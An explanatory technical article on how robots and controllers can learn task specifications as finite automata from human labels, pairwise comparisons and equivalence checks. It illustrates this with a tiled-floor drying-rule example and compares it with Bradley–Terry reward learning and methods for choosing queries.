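# Learning task specifications for robots and controllers from human pairwise comparisons

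## What is being learned, and the questions a person can answer

A person can specify a task for a robot or controller by comparing behaviours instead of writing instructions. A program shows the person two behaviours, the person says which is better, and after enough answers the program produces an explicit rule for judging behaviour. The subject draws on robotics and formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses exact descriptions of systems to prove their properties.

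*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) set a small task that later papers on learning specifications have reused. A robot moves one step at a time over a floor of square tiles. Most tiles are plain, but others hold water, a dryer, a recharging station or lava. The robot must reach a recharging station and must never touch lava. If it has been in the water, it must also pass over a dryer before it recharges.

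Anyone can follow the drying rule, but few people could write it in a form that a planning program can use. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before, after or since something else, it reads

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown))

Yellow stands for recharging, blue for water and brown for dryer. H means "at every step so far", P means "at least once so far" and S means "since". The formula means that whenever the robot is on a recharging tile and has ever been in water, it has stayed out of the water since it last visited a dryer. Writing such a formula takes close knowledge of both the logic and the robot's surroundings. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason non-experts struggle to do it.

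Describing the task in ordinary language avoids the notation, but people leave things out. In the running example of *L∗LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), the user mentions the lava and the recharging station but forgets the rule about drying. Even a perfect translation from English to logic would lack that rule. The user could instead steer the robot through the task and let it learn from the demonstration, which works on a tiled floor but less well elsewhere. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of robot arms with many joints and aggressive driving manoeuvres, which people find hard to demonstrate and hard to score with a number. People find it easier to say which of two attempts was better.

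### Specifications and reward functions

A trajectory is one complete behaviour of a robot or controller, written as a sequence of states or events. For the floor task, it is enough to list the types of tile visited in order, such as "water, dryer, recharge".

A specification is a rule that sorts trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable. Mathematically, it is the set of acceptable trajectories, or equivalently a function that returns 1 for a trajectory in the set and 0 for any other. A reward function gives behaviour a number, with higher being better, but sets no threshold for what is good enough. Under the floor specification, a route of eight steps and a route of forty are equally acceptable if both obey the rules. A reward function can rank them, but one cannot tell from scores such as 7 and 4 whether both routes are acceptable, only one, or neither.

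Most work on robot learning computes a trajectory's reward by adding up a reward for each step, which depends only on the current state. A reward that depends only on the current tile cannot express the drying rule. Consider the trajectories "water, dryer, recharge" and "dryer, water, recharge". Only the first is acceptable, because in the second the robot is wet when it recharges. But both contain the same three tiles, so their total rewards are equal no matter what reward a designer gives each tile.

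Discounting, the common practice of shrinking later rewards by a constant factor per step, gives these two routes different scores, but it still cannot score every acceptable route above every unacceptable one. The acceptable route visits water before the dryer, and earlier rewards count for more, so it scores higher only if water earns more than the dryer. But "dryer, plain, recharge" is acceptable and "water, plain, recharge" is not, so the dryer must earn more than water, which contradicts the first requirement.

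The reward lacks memory. In their 2017 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two missing bits: whether the robot is wet, and whether it has ever recharged while wet. A designer who knows this can add both bits to the state and write an ordinary reward over the expanded state. A learning program starts without information about which parts of the past matter, and if it stores the whole history, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Reward machines keep some memory without storing the whole history. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes them as finite automata (defined below) that output rewards, so the reward for a step can depend on what happened earlier.

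Even when a task requires no memory, a reward that works on one floor can fail on another. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and the dryers and fitted a reward to demonstrations of the remaining task, recharging without touching lava. With a discount factor of 0.69 per step, a robot maximising that reward behaved correctly. When they deleted one recharging tile and changed nothing else, the highest-scoring path ran through the lava. They acknowledge that a different discount factor would have prevented this, but somebody would have had to notice the problem and retune. By contrast, the specification "reach a recharging tile and never touch lava" means the same thing on both floors. The example is a single constructed case and doesn't show how often such failures happen.

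Specifications are also easier to combine than reward functions. A trajectory satisfies two specifications if it belongs to both sets, whereas the effect of adding two reward functions depends on their relative scales. However, a yes/no rule cannot express every aim. "Run as fast as possible" has no natural cut-off, although a designer can sometimes replace it with a task that has one, such as "win the race".

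### Labels, comparisons and equivalence checks

A program learning an unknown specification can send three kinds of queries to a teacher, either a person or another program.

A label is a yes/no answer to whether one trajectory is acceptable. The papers call this question a membership query. For example, the answer for the trajectory "water, recharge" is no.

A comparison is a person's judgment of which of two trajectories is better. Shah and colleagues allow four replies: the first, the second, equal, or cannot compare. A user might answer "equal" for two safe routes of the same length, but "cannot compare" for a short route along the edge of the lava and a long one far from it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, offered the same choices to people watching pairs of short video clips. They counted "equal" as half a vote for each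 clip and discarded the pairs people could not compare.

In an equivalence check, the teacher judges a whole proposed specification. If it is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a trajectory that the proposal misjudges. For example, if the program proposes "reach a recharging tile and avoid lava", the teacher could return "water, recharge", which this lenient proposal wrongly accepts. The proposal "reach a recharging tile and avoid both lava and water" is too strict, and a suitable counterexample is "water, dryer, recharge", which it wrongly rejects.

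Equivalence checks are powerful and hard to come by. A user who could inspect a complete formal rule and find its mistakes would hardly need help writing one. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, already doubted that human experts would answer them correctly and described a substitute that uses only labels. The program draws trajectories at random, obtains a label for each, and treats any disagreement with its proposal as a counterexample. If it finds none, it accepts the proposal. For the i-th check it needs

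(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

labels, rounded up, where ε is the tolerable rate of disagreement and δ the tolerable chance of ever accepting a proposal that exceeds it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the first check takes 37 labels and the second 44. The guarantee covers only trajectories drawn from the same random source, so a rare but dangerous one can slip through.

A comparison gives less information about acceptability than a label does. A person may prefer a robot that recharges while wet to one that drives into lava, even though both trajectories are unacceptable. To learn a specification from comparisons, the program needs an assumption that links "better" to "acceptable", such as that the person never ranks an unacceptable trajectory equal to or above an acceptable one.

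### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it. Formally, it consists of a set of states, an alphabet of possible events, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and event, an initial state, and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole sequence.

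Three states are enough for the drying rule taken alone:

| Current state | after water | after dryer | after recharge | after any other tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry (initial, accepting) | wet | dry | dry | dry |
| wet (accepting) | wet | dry | failed | wet |
| failed (rejecting) | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The machine accepts "water, dryer, recharge" because it goes from dry to wet, back to dry, and stays dry. It rejects "dryer, water, recharge" because it stays dry, becomes wet, and then fails. The states are the robot's memory, and they hold the same two bits as before. A robot that ends its run wet still passes, because this rule forbids only recharging while wet. A separate rule with its own automaton requires the robot to recharge at all, and a standard construction merges several automata into one that accepts only the sequences that all of them accept.

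Automata suit learning because they are explicit, so an engineer can read one and a planner can use one directly. A specification consistent with every answer so far is a candidate, and learning consists largely of eliminating candidates. Because infinitely many automata agree with any finite collection of labels, elimination alone never finishes, so programs look for the smallest automaton that fits. Finding it is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, though Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that existing solvers find it efficiently in practice.

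### The Bradley–Terry model

Researchers who learn reward functions from comparisons usually expect people to be inconsistent, and they describe the inconsistency with the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The chance that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B grows with A's advantage in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

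Here R(A) is the total reward of A, and exp is the exponential function. If R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1, the probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. To learn a reward, a program searches for the function R that makes the person's actual answers most probable.

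Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, 0.73, as rewards of 2 and 1, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level. Christiano and colleagues adjusted their learned rewards to average zero, which is harmless when the aim is to make a robot do as well as it can. But a specification needs a dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, and under this model comparisons cannot determine where that line is.

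### Two lines of work

Research on learning automata by asking questions goes back to L∗, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L∗ uses labels and equivalence checks. It keeps a table of answers and treats two opening sequences as leading to the same state if every continuation tried so far gets the same answer after both. Once the table is coherent, L∗ proposes an automaton, and each counterexample enlarges the table. Angluin wrote a year later that the running time grows polynomially with the number of states in the smallest correct automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. In much of the later work the teacher is a program, which can answer any number of yes/no questions without tiring.

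By 2012 several groups had used human rankings or ratings to train simple learning systems, usually with features that the designers chose by hand. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues used a program to construct pairs of driving trajectories for people to compare, and learned a reward function for a simulated car from the answers. That same year Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-chosen features with neural networks and trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots, with people judging less than 1% of what the agents did. Researchers still collect comparisons. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of human–robot collaboration from 2020 to 2025 and lists seven that collected preferences and seven that collected yes/no or numerical ratings, with two studies on both lists.

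Automata learning produced exact rules but depended on a teacher who could label trajectories reliably. Reward learning worked with ordinary people, but it produced numbers with no dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In a paper published in conference proceedings in May 2025, Shah and colleagues combined labels with comparisons in a single procedure. Hsiung and colleagues dropped labels and paired comparisons with equivalence checks. One group argues that people are better at comparing than at labelling, and the other that they are better at comparing than at giving numerical values.

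Comparisons are unnecessary in principle. Shah and colleagues observe that, with finitely many candidates, a program can always pick a trajectory on which two candidates disagree, ask for its label, and repeat until one candidate is left. The case for comparisons is practical and depends on how the work is divided. In their floor task, the rule about lava and recharging is built into the robot, since an expert can write it once for every floor. The user supplies only the drying rule, by answering questions about particular trajectories, and the program merges the two automata.

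## How a comparison rules out candidate specifications

A person who calls one trajectory better than another has not called either of them acceptable. Shah and colleagues bridge the gap with an assumption about the person: if trajectory y is at least as good as trajectory x, and x is acceptable, then y is acceptable too. Write x ⪯ y for "y is at least as good as x", and let φ be the function that returns 1 for acceptable trajectories and 0 for the rest. The assumption is then

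x ⪯ y implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y)

A person's preferences are membership-respecting if the person always ranks acceptable trajectories strictly above unacceptable ones. The person may rank two acceptable trajectories, or two unacceptable ones, in any way.

The relation ⪯ is a preorder, which means that every trajectory is at least as good as itself, and that if y is at least as good as x and z is at least as good as y, then z is at least as good as x. The second property lets a program infer some comparisons without asking for them. Unlike a simple ranking, a preorder allows ties, which correspond to the answer "equal", and pairs with no order between them, which correspond to "cannot compare".

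### Four trajectories and sixteen candidates

Suppose the program has to learn the drying rule from only four trajectories on the tiled floor:

- a: water, recharge
- b: dryer, water, recharge
- c: water, dryer, recharge
- d: plain, recharge

Each is either acceptable or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidates. The true specification accepts c and d.

The program first has the user compare a and b. Of the 16 candidates, 4 accept both, 4 accept only a, 4 accept only b, and 4 reject both.

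| Answer | Meaning | Candidates removed | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| b is better | a ⪯ b, but not b ⪯ a | the 4 that accept a and reject b | 12 |
| a is better | b ⪯ a, but not a ⪯ b | the 4 that accept b and reject a | 12 |
| equal | a ⪯ b and b ⪯ a | the 8 that accept only one of the two | 8 |
| cannot compare | neither | none | 16 |

The answer "b is better" does not rule out candidates that reject both trajectories or candidates that accept both, since b can be better than a when both are good enough. Labeling trajectory a as acceptable or unacceptable would remove 8 of the 16 candidates either way, because half of them accept a.

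An answer of "equal" removes as many candidate specifications as a label does, so a user who says "equal" but means "I can't tell" may remove the true specification. Answering "cannot compare" would not have removed it.

Suppose the user says that b is better than a, c is better than b, and d is better than c. The number of candidates falls from 16 to 12, then 8, then 5. The program now has a full ranking, and each remaining candidate accepts everything above some cutoff: nothing, only d, c and d, everything but a, or all four. Three comparisons were enough because each happened to compare neighbours in the ranking. In an unlucky order, the program would have needed five comparisons.

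The program can now find the true specification by binary search, using labels. The user labels c acceptable, which leaves three candidates, and b unacceptable, which leaves only the true one. Without comparisons, the program would have needed four labels.

The saving in labels grows quickly with the number of trajectories. A strict ranking of n trajectories has n + 1 possible cutoffs, and each label can rule out about half of them, so 10 labels are enough for 1,000 trajectories. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, describe a version that labels the two ends first and then repeatedly halves the interval between them, using at most log₂ n + 2 labels. But ranking 1,000 trajectories can take more than 8,500 comparisons. Cui and Sato (2020) argue in *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* that most of this sorting is wasted,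 since classification only requires finding which side of the cutoff each item is on.

### Why labels are still needed

A specification that accepts everything gives φ(x) = φ(y) = 1 for every pair, so φ(x) ≤ φ(y) holds whatever the user answers. The inequality also holds for a specification that rejects everything, since both values are then 0. As Shah and colleagues note, every preference order is therefore membership-respecting for both specifications. Comparisons can never rule out either one, and both were among the five candidates left after the full ranking.

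The program must learn of at least one unacceptable trajectory to rule out "accept everything" and at least one acceptable trajectory to rule out "reject everything". If both of these specifications are candidates, and the true specification accepts some trajectories and rejects others, the program needs at least two labels (the example above used exactly two) or counterexamples that give the same information.

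Comparisons can still distinguish between some pairs of candidates without labels. If one candidate accepts x and rejects y, while another accepts y and rejects x, any answer except "cannot compare" removes at least one of them.

This guarantee does not hold when one candidate is a stricter version of the other, as with "recharge and avoid lava" with and without the drying rule. The user will probably rank a trajectory that breaks only the drying rule below one that follows every rule and above one that enters lava. Both rankings are consistent with both candidates, so neither candidate can be ruled out. A single label on that trajectory would show whether the specification includes the drying rule.

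Reward functions learned with the Bradley–Terry model have the same gap. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), a paper on choosing among a language model's responses, closes it by adding an "outside option" with a reward of zero, which a person can choose instead of a response. A positive reward then means that the response is acceptable. But choosing between one response and the outside option amounts to a yes/no judgment of that response, so the method still uses a form of label.

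Cui and Sato avoid yes/no questions by adding a second kind of comparison: which of two items is harder to classify? They assume that harder items lie closer to the cutoff. Their program collects a small group of the hardest items, compares each remaining item with those in the group, and classifies it by majority vote. Even if 40% of the ordinary comparisons are wrong, the group needs no more than 35 items. Items in the group get random labels unless the program runs the procedure again on them. Those random labels may be harmless in a large data set, but borderline cases are often the ones that matter in a safety specification.

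### The elimination loop

Shah and colleagues combine labels and comparisons in one general procedure. The program starts with a finite set of candidates and an empty record of answers. While more than one candidate remains, it queries the user for a label or a comparison, adds the answer to the record, and removes every candidate that conflicts with it. Choosing which query to make is a separate problem.

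The loop ends with either one candidate or none. If none remains, either some answers broke the rules or the true specification was never in the initial set. The program can sometimes fix the first problem by finding and dropping the conflicting answers.

A program that used only comparisons could run forever, because the two extreme specifications would never be ruled out. Shah and colleagues therefore require every round to have at least some positive probability p of requesting a useful label, meaning a label on a trajectory about which two remaining candidates disagree. The loop then ends with probability 1. Each useful label removes at least one candidate, so N candidates require at most N − 1 useful labels, and the expected number of rounds is at most (N − 1)/p. For 16 candidates and p = 0.1, this bound is 150 rounds.

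The minimum chance of asking for a useful label in each round has to be a fixed number above zero. Suppose the chance is 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, and keeps halving. These chances add up to 1/2, so in at least half of all runs the program would never ask for a useful label.

In practice, elimination can be much faster than such bounds suggest. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that learns temporal-logic formulas from labels rather than comparisons, with optional hints in ordinary language from the teacher. The program keeps one formula as its current guess and picks another that also fits the answers so far. It then searches for a trajectory on which the two disagree, and the teacher's label for that trajectory eliminates one of them. If no such trajectory exists, the formulas are equivalent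 and the program drops the second one without a query.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, with a simulated teacher (a program that answers in place of a person). When the learning program compared its guess with every rival formula, it found all 36 targets. For the 20 targets where it could ask about any sequence of events, it needed an average of 6.2 labels beyond an initial ten, even with as many as 5.1 million candidates. However, the targets were small, and the learning program knew the size of each to within one symbol. The simulated teacher's labels were also always correct, so the tests did not measure how well people would label the same trajectories.

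### Does "better" follow "acceptable"?

The membership-respecting condition holds when a person judges trajectories by a cost function and accepts those below a cutoff. Suppose the person prefers shorter routes and accepts any route of up to twenty steps. If route x is acceptable and route y is at least as good, then y is no longer than x, so y also has at most twenty steps. The same argument works for any cost function and any cutoff.

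Earlier work on classification with comparisons relied on this kind of structure. In an example from Kane and colleagues, a label records whether someone liked a film, and a comparison records which of two films the person liked more. Both answers come from the same feeling, so it would be odd for them to conflict. In *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2017), Xu, Zhang and colleagues ask a person which of two items is more likely to belong to the positive class. They allow a small share of wrong answers, and they count a comparison as wrong only if it ranks a negative item above a positive one. Shah and colleagues later adopted nearly the same condition.

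A user can prefer an unacceptable robot trajectory to an acceptable one, because "better" may include speed or smoothness, while "acceptable" may depend only on whether the robot followed the rules. Suppose the dryer in trajectory c is at the far end of the floor, so c takes forty steps, while b takes five. The user would label b unacceptable, because the robot recharges while wet, but prefer it to c for its speed. The ranking from worst to best is now a, c, b, d.

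The answer "b is better than c" rules out the true specification, which accepts c and d but not b, because it is not a cutoff in this ranking. The five remaining candidates are all wrong. They accept nothing, only d, only b and d, everything except a, or all four. The program could reasonably label either b or c next, since either label would split the five candidates into groups of two and three.

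If the first question is about b, the user says no. The next question is about d, the user says yes, and the program returns "accept only d", which forbids the slow but lawful route. If the first question is about c instead, the user says yes. The next question is about a, the user says no, and the program returns "accept everything but a", which allows the robot to recharge while wet.

Every label in both runs is correct, and neither run contains a contradiction. The program would detect the problem only if it queried both b and c, but it skips whichever comes second because it treats the first label as settling both. So when the assumption fails, the loop can return a single wrong specification that looks like a correct one.

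It is unclear how often people's preferences fail in this way. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded driving with traffic rules and found that drivers frequently broke the speed limit and broke the safe-distance rule even more often. This makes it plausible that some people would prefer a quick illegal manoeuvre to a slow legal one. But the drivers were not comparing trajectories, and people may hold a robot car to stricter standards than they follow themselves.

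*ScenicRules* (2026) comes closer to a test with people's actual comparisons. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues wrote 19 driving rules, grouped them by priority, and used the groups to predict which of two driving trajectories people would prefer. On an existing data set of 92 traffic scenarios, the predictions matched the combined human preference for 80.9% of pairs. The typical annotator agreed with the combined preference only about 84% of the time, so much of the remaining disagreement may be ordinary variation between people.

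Chang and colleagues tested a whole order of priorities, so the other 19% is not a failure rate for the membership-respecting condition. A wrong prediction can involve two trajectories that both break rules, and the condition allows people to rank those in any order. Limits in the data also meant leaving out the rules about progress and comfort, so the result reveals little about trading lawfulness for speed.

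One of their scenarios does show a conflict. Several pedestrians walk close to the car, and the rules favour swerving or changing lanes to keep more distance. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, even though this broke the clearance rule, because the pedestrians had caused the violation. If the clearance rule defines what is acceptable, these preferences are not membership-respecting. But the rule may be badly written, and the annotators may have considered holding course acceptable. Comparisons alone cannot show which reading is right, but labels from the same annotators could.

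A rule set by a regulator or a safety engineer may have a real and lasting conflict with what users like. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) starts from this possibility. It fixes the safety requirements in advance and uses preferences only to choose among safe behaviours, so it doesn't need to infer those requirements from preferences.

### Infinitely many candidates

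The elimination loop needs a finite set of candidates, so Shah and colleagues divide the infinitely many finite automata into finite levels by number of states. With the four kinds of event in the drying rule (water, dryer, recharge and any other tile), there are 2 automata with one state, 1,024 with two, and about 4.25 million with three, although many of these accept exactly the same trajectories. The program looks for the lowest level at which a single specification fits the answers. It uses a logical encoding to search for one that fits, rather than listing the automata one by one.

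For the drying rule, four labels rule out the first two levels. The user labels "plain", "plain, recharge" and "water" acceptable, and "water, recharge" unacceptable. A one-state automaton either accepts everything or rejects everything, so it can't fit. A two-state automaton would need one accepting state and one rejecting state. It would be in the accepting state after both "plain" and "water", so a recharge tile would lead to the same state in both cases. But the user labels "plain, recharge" and "water, recharge" differently, so the program has to move on to three states.

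The only specifications that no comparison can rule out are the two one-state automata, "accept everything" and "reject everything". A program that prefers simple candidates and receives no labels or counterexamples would therefore never get past these two, however many comparisons the user answered.

Even with labels, the simplest candidate that fits them can be wrong, because the labels may not yet cover the trajectory that exposes the error. Shah and colleagues therefore add equivalence checks. If a check finds a counterexample, the program records it as a new label, rules out the proposed automaton, and continues the search, trying automata with more states if necessary.

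Roy and Huang replace equivalence checks with random sampling, as Angluin suggested, but they sample only once, after their program has settled on a formula. The user labels P new trajectories. If all the labels agree with the formula, then with confidence 1 − δ the formula misjudges at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of trajectories from the same source. For 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, the user must label 300 trajectories, whereas the program needed about 16 on average to find the formula.

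## Choosing the next question

The elimination loop works with any steady supply of useful questions, but a person will answer only so many. Shah and colleagues measure the burden with a simple cost model:

total cost = a · (number of labels) + b · (number of comparisons)

Here a is the cost of a label and b is the cost of a comparison, so the cost ratio is a/b. Both costs are fixed, so a hard comparison costs the same as an easy one. A designer who wants to avoid labels wherever possible can set a to infinity.

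The program can't plan the least demanding sequence of questions in advance because that sequence depends on the user's answers. Comparisons are wasted if the user replies "cannot compare" every time. But if the user could have ranked all the trajectories, skipping comparisons rules out a binary search, and the program requests more labels than it needs.

The number of possible plans is also enormous. The example with four trajectories and 16 candidates allows ten questions: four labels and six comparisons. A plan must specify a follow-up question for every possible answer, and a comparison has four possible answers. There are 10 plans with one question, 60,400 with two, and about 8 × 10¹⁹ with three. If the program can ask about any sequence of up to ten events on the tiled floor, it has nearly a trillion choices for the first question alone. Shortcuts help in small cases, but Bıyık, Palan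 and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, note that finding the best sequence of comparisons is NP-hard in general. Most programs are therefore greedy, meaning that they choose the question that looks best now and ignore what comes later.

### From two candidates to two questions

In each round, Shah and colleagues' program picks two surviving candidates and finds two to four trajectories, including at least one that one candidate accepts and the other rejects. Even four trajectories allow only four label questions and six comparisons, so the program can check them all. It keeps the label question and the comparison that would leave the fewest of the two candidates in the worst case. It then uses sampling to estimate how much each possible answer would shrink the full set of candidates, and asks one of the two questions.

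The label always separates the two candidates, but the comparison may not, for instance when one candidate is a stricter version of the other.

To choose between the label and the comparison, the program uses a loss, a score between 0 and 1 where lower is better:

loss = (cost of the question / larger of the two costs) × (candidates left / candidates before)

In the 16-candidate example, a label leaves 8 candidates whichever answer the user gives, while a comparison can leave 12, depending on which trajectory the user prefers. Suppose a comparison takes 1 unit of effort and a label takes r units, with r at least 1. The label's loss is 8/16 = 0.5, and the comparison's is (1/r) × 12/16 = 0.75/r. The comparison therefore has the lower loss when a label takes more than 1.5 times as much effort as a comparison.

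A different measure is the effort per bit of information, where one bit halves the number of candidates. The label provides log₂(16/8) = 1 bit for r units of effort. The comparison provides log₂(16/12) = 0.415 bits for 1 unit, or 2.41 units per bit. By this measure, the comparison takes less effort only when r, the effort of a label relative to a comparison, is above about 2.4.

| Cost ratio | Loss of label | Loss of comparison | Price per bit, label | Price per bit, comparison |
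|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 4 | 2.41 |

These figures come from applying Shah and colleagues' formula to the example, and their paper does not report them. At cost ratios between 1.5 and 2.4, the loss favors the comparison even though the label is better value. For example, at a ratio of 2, two comparisons of separate pairs cost as much as one label, but they can leave 9 candidates while the label leaves 8.

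The gap widens at higher cost ratios. A comparison that the user answers with "cannot compare" removes no candidates, so its loss is 1/r, where r is the cost ratio. When r is 4, the loss is 0.25, half that of a label that removes 8 of the 16 candidates, so the formula gives a low-cost question a good score even when it removes no candidates.

### Two advisers

The program can't compute a question's loss before it has the answer, so it relies on two forecasts, which Shah and colleagues call experts. Each assigns a probability to the label and one to the comparison.

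The pessimistic adviser scores each question by its worst-case loss, as in the calculation above. This guards against questions that look good only if the user gives a helpful answer. The worst case excludes the reply "cannot compare", which never removes a candidate and would make every comparison look equally useless. As a result, the adviser can't detect a user who always gives that reply.

The historical adviser fills this gap by averaging the losses from labels and comparisons so far. If comparisons have worked well, perhaps because the user often answers "equal", their average loss falls and the adviser gives them a higher probability. Shah and colleagues expect this adviser to move towards labels when nearly all comparisons fail, but under their formula this happens only at low cost ratios. At a ratio of 4, failed comparisons average a loss of 0.25, so labels would have to remove more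 than three quarters of the candidates to do better.

The exp4 algorithm, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, decides which adviser to follow. It is a bandit algorithm, a type that learns which options work well by trying them. In each round it picks an adviser at random, with better odds for the one that has done better, and draws a question from that adviser's probabilities. After the user answers, it computes the actual loss and updates the odds.

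Exp4 guarantees that the program's total loss will not be much higher than if it had followed the better adviser throughout. This guarantee is modest because it doesn't compare either adviser with the best possible plan, and it covers only the loss, which is a rough measure of the burden on the user. It also matters most over long runs, while a person may stop after a few dozen questions.

Shah and colleagues also prove that this way of choosing questions meets the elimination loop's condition for ending, which is a fixed minimum chance of a useful label in every round. The label on offer is always useful because it separates two surviving candidates. The advisers convert losses to probabilities with the softmax function, which favours the option with the lower loss but always leaves the other some chance. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, an unscaled softmax gives the label at least a 27%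 chance of being chosen in every round. For 16 candidates, the expected number of rounds is then at most 56.

The scaling of the softmax affects the results. Shah and colleagues tuned it for labels that are far more burdensome to provide than comparisons. When the two were similarly burdensome, allowing comparisons sometimes increased the number of labels in their second test domain. They attribute this to both the tuning and the greedy choice of questions.

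### Distinguishing queries

Roy and Huang also compare two surviving candidates, but in their distinguishing queries they ask only for a label on a trajectory where the two temporal-logic formulas disagree. One candidate is the program's current guess, and the program has to choose which rival to test against it. Roy and Huang tried several orders, including starting with the rivals that behave most like the guess, those that behave least like it, and those whose distinguishing trajectory splits the remaining candidates most evenly. The last of these resembles Shah and colleagues' worst-case rule. The order made little difference when the program continued until no rival was left. On targets where it could ask about any sequence of events, the average number of labels ranged from 15.7 to 16.2 across these orders, including the initial ten.

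The order mattered a great deal when the program stopped after three rivals in a row produced no question. Testing the most similar rivals first found the target in 64 of 100 runs, while the even split and testing the least similar rivals first each found it in all 100. The most similar rivals were often the same formula as the guess, written differently, so no trajectory could separate the two and the program stopped too early. In simulated environments, where questions could include only physically possible trajectories, even the best order succeeded in only 64 of 80 runs.

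Random questions caught few of these failures. Stopping early in the environments left 135 wrong formulas, and Roy and Huang tested each on up to 300 random trajectories, which exposed 21 of the formulas as wrong. The trajectories on which the other formulas went wrong were too rare to turn up by chance, which is a good reason to search for them.

The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, for example that something required is missing. When the program used correct hints to narrow the search, the average number of labels fell from 16.2 to 14.6, and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the environments. Incorrect hints used this way cut the success rate from 100% to 74%, and to 54% in the environments. When the program used hints only to decide which rivals to test first, incorrect ones did no harm as long as it went on to test every rival. This use is safer, but it saved very few labels.

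### Choosing comparisons for reward functions

A program that learns a reward function with the Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate function a weight, and after each answer it reduces the weight of the candidates that made that answer unlikely. It can't eliminate a candidate outright, because any answer is possible under any reward function. Sadigh and colleagues chose the comparison they expected to remove the most weight in total, a rule known as volume removal.

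Bıyık and colleagues found that this rule gives the highest possible score to a comparison between two identical trajectories. Every candidate predicts each answer to that comparison with probability one half, so either answer halves every candidate's weight. The rule counts this as removing half the volume, even though the candidates' relative weights are unchanged. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best pair usually stopped at a more useful one.

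Even when the trajectories differ, volume removal tends to select pairs that people find hard to judge. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate, and it considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume removal asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but few people could see the difference.

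Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the comparison with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty of a person who knows their own reward function

Both terms are in bits. The gain is high when the program can't predict the answer but the person would find it easy to give. Suppose half of the candidates give trajectory A a higher reward than B, and the other half give B a higher reward by the same margin. The program's uncertainty is then 1 bit whatever the margin. If the margin is 0, the person is guessing and the gain is 0. If the margin is 1, the person picks the better trajectory 73% of the time and the gain is 0.16 bits. If it is 3, the person is right 95% of the time and the gain is 0.72 bits. Volume removal gives all three comparisons the same score. Information gain already favours easy questions, so no separate rule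 is needed to select them.

Choosing questions by information gain is also greedy, but Bıyık and colleagues prove a limit on how many extra questions this requires. With a finite set of possible questions, the greedy choice reaches a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence after at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 95% of the information, that is at most three times as many. They also subtract a penalty for each question, which can depend on how hard it is, and stop when no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Shah and colleagues' program instead continues until one candidate is left, and it counts every comparison equally, even one between two trajectories that the user can barely tell apart.

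Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules with 15 people on simulated driving and tossing tasks, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

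Later work suggests that information gain remains useful for larger models. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained neural-network reward functions on 60 simulated comparisons in each of 12 control tasks. They tried five ways of estimating the network's uncertainty and three rules for choosing questions. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five. The other rules, including the popular one of asking where several networks disagree most, sometimes did worse.

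Choosing questions by a rule takes fewer comparisons than choosing them at random, but the reduction is limited. In a simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), random questions took 958 comparisons to reduce the error in predicting preferences to 10%. Choosing by information gain took 563, and a newer rule called Boundary Lookahead took 413. In the user study of *CRED* (2026), people answered six comparisons per task. On the tabletop task, the reward function learned from their answers had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true one, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. The two studies used different tasks and measures of success, so the difference in their comparison counts doesn't show that one rule is better than another.

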